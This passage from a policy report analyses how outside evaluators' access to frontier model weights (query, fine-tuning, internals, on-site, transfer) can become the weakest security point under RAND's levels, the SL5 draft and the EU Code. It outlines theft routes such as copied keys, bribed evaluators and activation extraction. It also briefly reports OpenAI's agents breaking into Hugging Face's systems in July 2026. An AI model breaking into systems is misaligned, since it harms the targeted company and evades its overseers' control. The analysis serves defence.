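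P = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

This assumes that attackers try both and that success against one doesn't change the chance of success against the other. RAND gives no yearly probability for a system at SL3, so this example uses an invented figure of 5 percent for each holder. The combined risk from two holders is then 9.75 percent a year, almost double the risk from one. With ten holders, it is about 40 percent.

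The increase is smaller if both holders run the same software and the same unpublished flaw would let an attacker into either. The risk stays at 5 percent if every successful attack on one would also work on the other, or if attackers can try only one of two equally secure holders. If one holder is less secure, attackers will presumably choose that one.

How long a recipient keeps a copy can matter more than how many recipients have one. If the risk of theft is a constant 5 percent a year, a laboratory that deletes the weights after one month has about a 0.4 percent chance of having them stolen. If it forgets to delete a backup for five years, the chance rises to about 23 percent.

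The LLaMA leak that Hurel and colleagues describe is the known case in which weights distributed for research became public. The Verge had reported it by 8 March 2023, according to RAND's references, weeks after Meta gave the model to approved researchers. RAND counts one, arguably two, known cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and this is one of them. The case shows that approving each recipient isn't enough if the recipients can copy the file, and that a single leak defeats the protection of every other copy. It is much weaker evidence about controlled transfer, where the weights are locked inside hardware, because Meta distributed weights that researchers could copy. One case also can't establish how often a single, carefully vetted laboratory would lose a copy.

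### Copies that the recipient cannot read

Appendix B of RAND's report, which details the security measures, mentions on-premises deployment by name only at SL5. At that level, RAND expects on-premises models to run in specialised versions of a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that normally guards encryption keys. To transfer weights at a lower level, a developer has to adapt general rules written mostly for storage sites it controls.

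One safer option is to transfer **an encrypted copy that runs only in attested hardware**. The recipient's machine runs the model inside a secure enclave. Before the developer lets the enclave use the weights, the hardware supplies a signed statement of which program the enclave is running, and the developer checks it, a process called attestation. If the decryption key never leaves the enclave, as RAND requires at SL4, a backup or a wrongly shared folder contains only data that no other machine can decrypt.

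The remaining danger is a physical attack on the machine. RAND found in mid-2024 that GPU enclaves had no protection against such attacks, which matters more here than in the developer's own data centre because the recipient controls the building. A dishonest administrator, or an attacker who recruited one, could have weeks alone with the hardware.

**A sealed machine**, the tamperproof device RAND proposes for SL5, is meant to deal with this. It stores both the weights and the keys, and its hardware can't output them. RAND considers this far more robust than the other approaches in its report, partly because it leaves less room for configuration errors. That would particularly help a recipient with a small security team. But the device was only a proposal in 2024, and RAND left open how these devices could copy weights to one another when a recipient needs more capacity.

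A thief can also steal the whole machine. At one data centre in Chicago, attackers incapacitated a guard and took server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. In their own workshop, thieves could freeze a machine's memory with liquid nitrogen to preserve the data, or fire a laser at a chip to make it malfunction. RAND thinks that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale have this expertise, but that skilled state actors can manage it. A modest tamper-resistant box might therefore stop criminals but not an OC4 operation. RAND's SL5 design also requires the device to stand in an environment that meets the SL4 rules, so the recipient would need round-the-clock guards and a ban on phones near the machine.

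The table compares the two locked forms with an ordinary file, assuming the hardware works as intended. Its entries are inferences from RAND's descriptions.

| Danger | Ordinary file | Encrypted copy in attested hardware | Sealed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra copies and misconfigured storage | Anyone who finds a copy can use it | Copies are unreadable elsewhere | The device doesn't release a copy |
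| Interception during delivery | Depends on encryption and care with the key | The thief gets encrypted data | The thief has to take the device and open it |
| Retention after the work ends | Depends on the recipient's deletion | The developer can require fresh permission for each period of use | The developer can collect the device |
| Physical attack at the recipient | The thief can copy the disk | The main weakness of GPU enclaves in 2024 | Depends on the enclosure and the guards |

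Neither locked form prevents distillation or other attacks that use the model's answers. The device or its signed program has to enforce query limits, because the developer may not be able to monitor a machine on someone else's network. Researchers also can't inspect the weights, as they could with an ordinary copy. They can send prompts or fine-tune, but they could do that through the developer's API. The main remaining reason to transfer the weights is to keep the recipient's own data private. A government institute, for example, may have classified test questions that it can't send to a company.

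### Government facilities and known transfers

A government facility may protect a copy better than the developer protects the original. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires protection equivalent to the US government standard for Top Secret and Sensitive Compartmented Information, so a facility built to that standard could already have the guards, secure rooms and vetted staff. If the facility is at least as secure as the developer and the copy is delivered securely, the transfer doesn't lower the system's security level.

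However, a classified network doesn't automatically meet SL5. RAND also requires eight independent layers of security, each able to hold if all the others fail. It names several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have had severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

The nearest public example of a transfer to such a facility is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported the agreement in January. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* says the company would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. By August, OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, which Los Alamos had moved to a classified network earlier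 that year (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

Running o3 on the laboratory's machine presumably required putting the weights there. OpenAI had already given customers access to o3, though not to its weights, and the laboratory uses the model for national security research rather than to evaluate it. The arrangement shows that a frontier developer will place a closed model on a government computer. How much this exposes the weights depends on whether the laboratory's administrators can read them or OpenAI has locked them as described above. Los Alamos National Laboratory had also worked with OpenAI on assessing the reasoning of o1, an earlier model, but that kind of assessment doesn't require a copy of the weights.

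None of the works discussed here identifies a frontier developer that gave unreleased weights to an outside evaluator or a government institute. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had even piloted white-box access to a closed model. A readable copy of the weights would have provided that access. This is only weak evidence that no such transfer has happened, since a developer and a government could have good reasons to keep one secret.

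## Which access is the weakest point at each security level

A readable copy of the weights on a weaker server can undo a developer's defences at any security level, while a plain query account does so only in unusual cases. To compare the five access tiers, suppose that every other path to the weights meets the level in question. A tier is then the weakest point at that level if the path through it does not meet it.

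Each cell of the table shows whether that type of access is the weakest point at that security level, the attack vector that matters most, and a measure that counters it. The vectors and measures come from RAND, with some details adapted to researchers. The pairings and the verdicts on weakest points are this report's own inferences.

| Tier | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
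| Query | **No.** Exposed credentials; multifactor login | **No.** Social engineering; hardware security keys | **Only if** a special endpoint escapes monitoring. Distillation; query limits and monitoring | **Only if** software alone guards the endpoint. Flaws in machine-learning software; specialised interface hardware | **Yes**, over the internet. Zero-days at scale; isolated network |
| Fine-tuning | **Only if** a copied key lets someone run code beside the weights. Exposed credentials; multifactor login | **Only if** a phished login does so. Social engineering; hardware security keys | **Yes** for code without an output cap, **no** for a short list of commands. Bribery; permitted interface | **Yes** if software alone contains the code or commands. Flaws in machine-learning software; hardware output limit | **Yes**, over the internet. Zero-days at scale; isolated network |
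| Internals | **Only if** a copied key lets someone request the weights. Exposed credentials; multifactor login | **Only if** a phished login does so. Social engineering; hardware security keys | **Yes** if activations are unlimited. Model extraction; permitted interface | **Yes** if software alone enforces the limit. Flaws in machine-learning software; hardware output limit | **Yes**, over the internet. Zero-days at scale; isolated network |
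| On-site | **No.** Planted devices; computers that block malicious code | **No.** Planted devices; guest network and logged visits | **Only if** visitors have wider access or weaker screening than staff. Bribery; insider-threat programme | **Only if** the visitor can reach the protected setup. Bribery; ban on third-party access | **Only if** the visitor works unsupervised or can reach the weights. Extortion; supervised access for everyone |
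| Weight transfer | **Only if** the holder is below SL1. Less secure copies; access control | **Only if** the holder is below SL2. Less secure copies; monitoring of copies | **Only if** the holder is below SL3. Vendors with access; matching supplier security | **Only if** the holder is below SL4. Vendors with access; ban on third-party access | **Only if** the holder is below SL5. Breaking into secure hardware; sealed machine |

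An access arrangement that is too weak for one security level is also too weak for every higher level until someone repairs it. One that meets only SL2, for example, falls short of SL3, SL4 and SL5. The useful fact about each arrangement is therefore the lowest level it fails to meet.

### Copied keys and weak holders at SL1 and SL2

Amateurs and lone professionals mostly exploit ordinary flaws such as weak passwords and outdated software. Up to SL2, a transfer of the weights to a less secure holder is therefore almost the only type of access that could be the weakest point. But a researcher's own code can also be the weakest point at these levels if it runs beside the weights behind a weak login.

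Suppose an evaluator's program runs on the machine that holds the weights, with no limit on its output. If an API key is all that's needed to run a program, an amateur who finds the key in published test code can submit one that saves the weights and sends them out. This access path is at level 0, so it is the weakest point at SL1. If the service also asks for a code from a phone, the amateur will probably fail, but a professional criminal can get past this check with a rented phishing service. The path is then at level 1 and is the weakest point at SL2. A hardware security key would raise it to level 2.

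The same reasoning applies to an internals service that lets users request parameters directly. At these levels, the weakest point is access that lets someone with a stolen login copy the weights directly, which rules out a service that returns only text.

RAND says the most important concern at SL2 is making sure no blind spots remain. A research service can easily become one if a small team sets it up outside the company's normal login system. Dishonest evaluators don't become a concern until SL3.

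### Insiders at SL3

At SL3 the attacker may be the evaluator, or a criminal group that has bribed the evaluator. If the developer has made its employees' accounts safe against a bribed employee, an identical account is also safe against a bribed evaluator, so it need not be the weakest point. The evaluator is one more person an attacker can approach, which makes an attempt more likely but doesn't lower the security level of this type of access.

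At SL3, an on-site account is the weakest point when it is less secure than a staff account. It might let the visitor read weights that employees can reach only through a permitted interface. The developer might also have screened the visitor less thoroughly than its staff, or let the visitor's employer manage the laptop. Supervised access through a locked-down terminal is not the weakest point.

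Internals access is the weakest point at SL3 if the service returns unlimited activations. This is one of the less certain entries in the table because it is based on the linear algebra described earlier, not on a reported theft. Capping total output or restricting researchers to a set of certified functions would raise the security of this path to SL3.

Researchers' code also needs a cap, because a program running beside the weights can copy them. A fine-tuning service with a short list of commands isn't the weakest point, as long as researchers can't install packages or download an unlimited number of adapters. The form of query access to avoid is a special endpoint without query limits or monitoring. At SL3, fine-tuning and access to model internals are therefore more likely than query access to be the weakest point, but a restricted version of either can be safer than an unmonitored query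 account.

The SL3 benchmark also requires two independent layers of security, because attackers may have a way around any one. A login followed by an output cap might count as two layers, but if both run on the same server, someone who takes over that server defeats both at once.

### Software limits at SL4

Many arrangements that pass at SL3 fail at SL4, even when the researcher does the same things, because an OC4 attacker may be able to use an unpublished flaw to switch off a software limit. This applies whether researchers run their own code, access activations or only send ordinary queries.

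This changes the ranking of the tiers. Unlimited activations are already the weakest point at SL3, so the new problem at SL4 is small results whose size is capped by software. A probe score might carry only two bytes of useful information, but an attacker who broke in could send far more over the same cable unless hardware limited how much it could carry.

RAND asks for four independent security layers at SL4, and says the remaining attack surface should be small enough for people to review and test comprehensively, often by hand. This standard is easier to meet for a service that accepts and returns text than for one that accepts a new experiment each day. Deep research can still run on a fixed set of reviewed operations, but each operation added to the set uses some of the reviewers' capacity.

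For a released model, a research account with the same route and limits as customers' accounts isn't the weakest point, because withdrawing it wouldn't close the route. For an unreleased model, the evaluator's endpoint may be the only route in from the internet, in which case it can be the weakest point.

Transferring the weights to an equally secure holder breaks the SL4 ban on third-party access, but it doesn't create a route to them with protection below level 4 if the holder can stop OC4 attackers. Since RAND's benchmarks aren't compliance rules, a developer could still choose to make such a transfer, but it would need strong evidence about the recipient's defences.

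### Internet connections at SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Every tier of remote access may therefore be insecure at SL5, including an API that returns only text. An attacker might be able to break into the server through the connection, even if the text reveals nothing useful.

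The SL5 benchmark makes an exception for models in production, which would run in sealed devices that RAND still considered a research goal. If a developer serves customers this way, a researcher using the same service adds no new path to the weights. Letting researchers query an unreleased model over the internet does add one, and that access becomes the weakest point. Supervised on-site work, which involves more personal contact than any remote tier, is the only form of outside access that fits the benchmark reasonably well.

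The SL5 Task Force has since turned the idea into a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Version 0.1 covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and isn't yet a complete standard. The task force also plans to produce a roadmap and working prototypes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

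Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models are close to automating AI research, and which may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. They therefore forbid any connection between the SL5 network and outside networks. Under this rule, an outside researcher can't have query access from home, however few tokens the account allows.

The weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated parts of this network. Despite the name, they are larger than the secure enclaves inside a chip. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research that needs the weights all take place there, under these rules:

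- Each Weight Enclave stays in one building and has no direct network connection to another.
- Hardware limits how much data can leave. The draft gives no figure, because the right limit depends on the size of the model.
- Only tested and signed code may run, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside.

The ban on interactive coding would seriously hinder interpretability researchers, who often choose the next measurement after seeing the last one. They could prepare a signed set of operations in advance, or test their code on a less important model outside the Weight Enclave. The draft also suggests removing a model's written reasoning before sending its answer out, to save bandwidth. An evaluator who studies that reasoning would have to analyze it inside the enclave.

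Thiergart and colleagues also warn about "composition attacks", in which someone combines permitted operations to get secret data out. This matters for internals access because reading a weight matrix one column at a time through an activation-patching tool would fit this description. Current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent such attacks, so signing each operation isn't enough. Possible remedies are to fix the order of operations in firmware, or to allow only combined operations that someone has checked as a whole.

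The draft has no separate rules for outside evaluators, but it does say who may enter the secure rooms. People with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, though two authorised people must always be present. Everyone else, including vendors and employees one clearance below the top, needs a continuous escort, and the company logs what they do. A visiting evaluator could presumably work under these conditions.

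An evaluator's test materials could be harder to admit than the evaluator. The draft requires all outside data, explicitly including evaluation data and prompts, to go first to a separate area, where it is screened for jailbreaks and other inputs that might make a model misbehave. A safety evaluator's test set may consist largely of such inputs, so the screen would probably flag it and a person would have to decide whether to let it through.

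### What the EU Code requires

Few companies are trying to meet the SL5 draft today, but providers of advanced models in the European Union can already use the EU's Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted when the Code was released in July 2025 that it is voluntary. The relevant terms are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter's chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models with the obligations it addresses.

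A company that signs the Code must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The first two groups roughly match OC1 to OC3, so the least demanding goal under the Code comes close to SL3. This is an inference, because the Code doesn't prescribe a RAND level. Companies must, however, tell the EU's AI Office how far their measures match outside guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report as an example.

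The measures come from several of RAND's levels. Companies must encrypt stored weights, keep a register of every copy, and check every six months who and what has access. They must also review any software interface that can reach unreleased weights and harden it, for instance by limiting output. Periodic integrity tests for staff and confidential computing appear in RAND's framework only at SL4, and the Code requires confidential computing "as appropriate". The Code limits the number of people who can use unhardened interfaces but gives no figure. A company may replace a listed measure if it explains how the alternative meets the same objective.

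A company is exempt from these duties if its model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, because stealing the weights would then give a thief little they couldn't get legally.

The same chapter also normally requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release. A company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. Evaluators should have adequate access, which may include activations, gradients and logits. The company must consider how deeper access affects security and protect the evaluation accordingly, and evaluators need their own information-security procedures.

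How deep "adequate" access should go remains open. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to standards in the Code: black-box access to best practice, grey-box access to the state of the art, and white-box access to "more innovative" methods. On this reading, a company that wants to go beyond current practice will move towards the internals tier, where it needs the SL3 output limits.

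After release, evaluators should also get free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The European Commission lets companies provide this access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights, so a company can choose a tier that suits its security. For a model it wants to keep secret, a monitored API would usually be the easiest to protect.

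RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for people and software to examine queries for signs of distillation, but under the Code, a company may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs from evaluations before release without their express permission. A company could ask for permission limited to security checks, or count queries and bytes without reading the content. Counting would catch an attempt to move a terabyte but could miss someone copying a narrow skill with a few thousand prompts. Getting permission in advance would therefore protect the weights better, but it would make the evaluator somewhat less independent.

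### Where developers stand

The table does not rate the security of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Placing a company in a column requires evidence about its actual systems, and a security target shows only which attackers the company intends to withstand. Brundage et al. (2026) concluded that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

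Company policies have long linked security to capability. RAND cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as examples of voluntary policies, and observed in 2024 that such frameworks hadn't yet defined concrete plans for security measures. RAND was describing early versions from 2023, so its observation doesn't show what the companies have done since.

The newer documents don't guarantee independent checks either. The Code calls for regular outside security reviews if a company lacks the expertise to test its own measures. A company that considers its own staff competent could argue that it needs none. In the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or a site security manager certifies the secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

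There is better evidence that SL5 is still a future goal. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and a former chief from Google DeepMind, but their contributions don't show how secure any of these companies is. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also treats SL5 as something to build, and proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

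For now, the SL3 column is the most useful for decisions about outside access, because the Code already requires signatories to plan for insiders and the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 work inside the companies. Whether these evaluators' accounts are the weakest point depends on whether they have wider permissions or weaker screening than staff. Developers should also check now for special query endpoints without monitoring and for research code that starts with a copied key. They should look for copied keys first, because a copied key can prevent a developer from meeting even modest security goals.

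The SL4 column matters mainly for planning, because adding a hardware output limit to a data centre takes longer than changing an account's permissions. Thiergart and colleagues warn that accelerator security features take years to develop and that buyers must request them before the chip design is final. A developer that expects to give researchers deep access to a model at SL4 therefore has to design the interface well before it needs one.

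### How well RAND's scores support the table

RAND's scores assume a target at SL1, so they help to show when a defence becomes necessary, but not how often it works once installed. The verdicts for SL3 and above therefore rely on the experts' judgement that each level's benchmark would stop the attackers it is designed for. Nobody has published success rates for the same attacks against systems at each level.

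The scores also leave out an attacker who already has a researcher's account. Suppose a theft requires stealing a login and then breaking in through the interface, and each step has a 50 percent chance of success. An outsider would succeed 25 percent of the time, while a corrupt evaluator, who already has a login, would succeed 50 percent of the time. A score for the full attack would therefore underestimate the danger from the evaluator.

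Another weakness is the cut-off for including a measure, which RAND set at a score above 1, or a chance of more than 20 percent. The table shows what would happen to the nine example vectors introduced at the start if the cut-off were a score above 2, or a chance of more than 40 percent.

| Attack vector | Enters with a score above 1 | Enters with a score above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a zero-day | SL2 | SL3 |
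| Social engineering | SL1 | SL1 |
| Code vulnerabilities in access control | SL3 | SL4 |
| Less secure copies | SL1 | SL3 |
| Model distillation | SL3 | SL5 |
| Side-channel attacks | SL4 | SL5 |
| Planted portable devices | SL1 | SL3 |
| Vendors with access to information | SL3 | SL4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | SL3 | SL3 |

A higher cut-off than RAND's would change the ratings of seven of the nine attack methods. Distillation's rating would change most in the direction that matters for query access, so distillation alone would give little reason to treat an unmonitored endpoint as the weakest point at SL3. Bribery's rating would stay the same, so the conclusion about on-site accounts depends less on the cut-off. RAND's lower cut-off is a choice, though it seems reasonable for weights whose theft nobody can reverse.

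The levels are also only ranks. They show whether one path is weaker than another, which is all the definition of a binding weakness requires, but they don't show how much weaker it is. A fall from SL4 to SL3 may not be as bad as a fall from SL2 to SL1. The ranks also can't show whether 50 evaluators at level 3 are more dangerous than one, although 50 give attackers more opportunities.

According to RAND, experts largely agreed about digital attacks such as stealing credentials, but disagreed widely about physical attacks, suppliers and human intelligence. The findings about copied keys are therefore better supported than those about visitors and transfers. The cells for extraction and distillation are uncertain, as are all estimates of AI-specific attacks.

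The experts disagree more at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker. If they are right, any arrangement that passes at SL3 also passes at SL4 and SL5. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, no access tier can be the weakest point at SL5, because the developer's other paths will fail there too. Both views leave the SL1 to SL3 columns largely unchanged.

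RAND gives reasons why the scores could be too low. Many attacks by states never become public, and outside experts don't know some of the methods used. A state can also reuse a tool it has already developed, with little extra effort. These problems affect the highest levels most. Since 2024, progress in AI has also given less capable attackers new abilities.

### Attackers who use AI models

An OC3 group differs from a lone OC2 attacker partly because it has a team of experienced professionals. If an AI model can do much of the team's work, the lone attacker may not need one.

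The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes results that suggest this. Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete every task in CyBench, which tests whether AI agents can find and exploit software flaws without help. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) built by the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-5.5 also had the highest success rate per token across various autonomous tasks.

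Neither result shows that one person with a model is as capable as an OC3 group. A test network may lack the defenders and monitoring of a real company, and completing a range doesn't involve bribing anyone or entering a building. But the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that AI agents can also break into a real company's systems. The 2024 scores may no longer describe what attackers can do.

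The table shows how much this could matter if AI gave each category of attacker the hacking skills of the next one up, while their money, physical access and ability to recruit people stayed the same. This shift is deliberately large, and the test results don't establish its true size. The table reruns the fine-tuning row for a service that executes researchers' own code. The levels before the shift follow from the reasoning above.

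| Protection around the code | Level before | First binds at | Level after | First binds at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copied key starts the program | 0 | SL1 | 0 | SL1 |
| Login also needs a code from a phone | 1 | SL2 | 0 | SL1 |
| Hardware security key, no output cap | 2 | SL3 | 1 | SL2 |
| Hardware security key, sealed environment and software output cap | 3 | SL4 | 2 | SL3 |
| Approved programs and hardware output limit | 4 | SL5 | 4 | SL5 |

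The third arrangement's security level falls because an OC2 attacker with better hacking skills could take over the evaluator's computer after the evaluator logs in. The sealed environment's level falls because an OC3 group could now find the kind of software flaw that previously took an OC4 operation to find. The hardware limit keeps its level because better hacking doesn't increase how much data a cable can carry. This assumes that software can't change the limit.

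The columns showing where each arrangement first becomes the weakest point still apply only if the developer's other paths meet that security level. The same AI-assisted attackers would also threaten staff accounts and the main network. If those defences fall from SL3 to SL2 along with the research service, the service is not the single weakest point at SL3, and closing it wouldn't restore that level. To regain SL3, the developer would have to strengthen all three.

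Developers can use AI models to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but they may not do so equally everywhere. If a company repairs its main systems first and leaves an old research server for later, that server becomes the weakest point. Moving the hardware output limit from SL4 to SL3 for any service that runs researchers' code would protect against this, even if no one knows exactly how much AI has improved attackers' skills.
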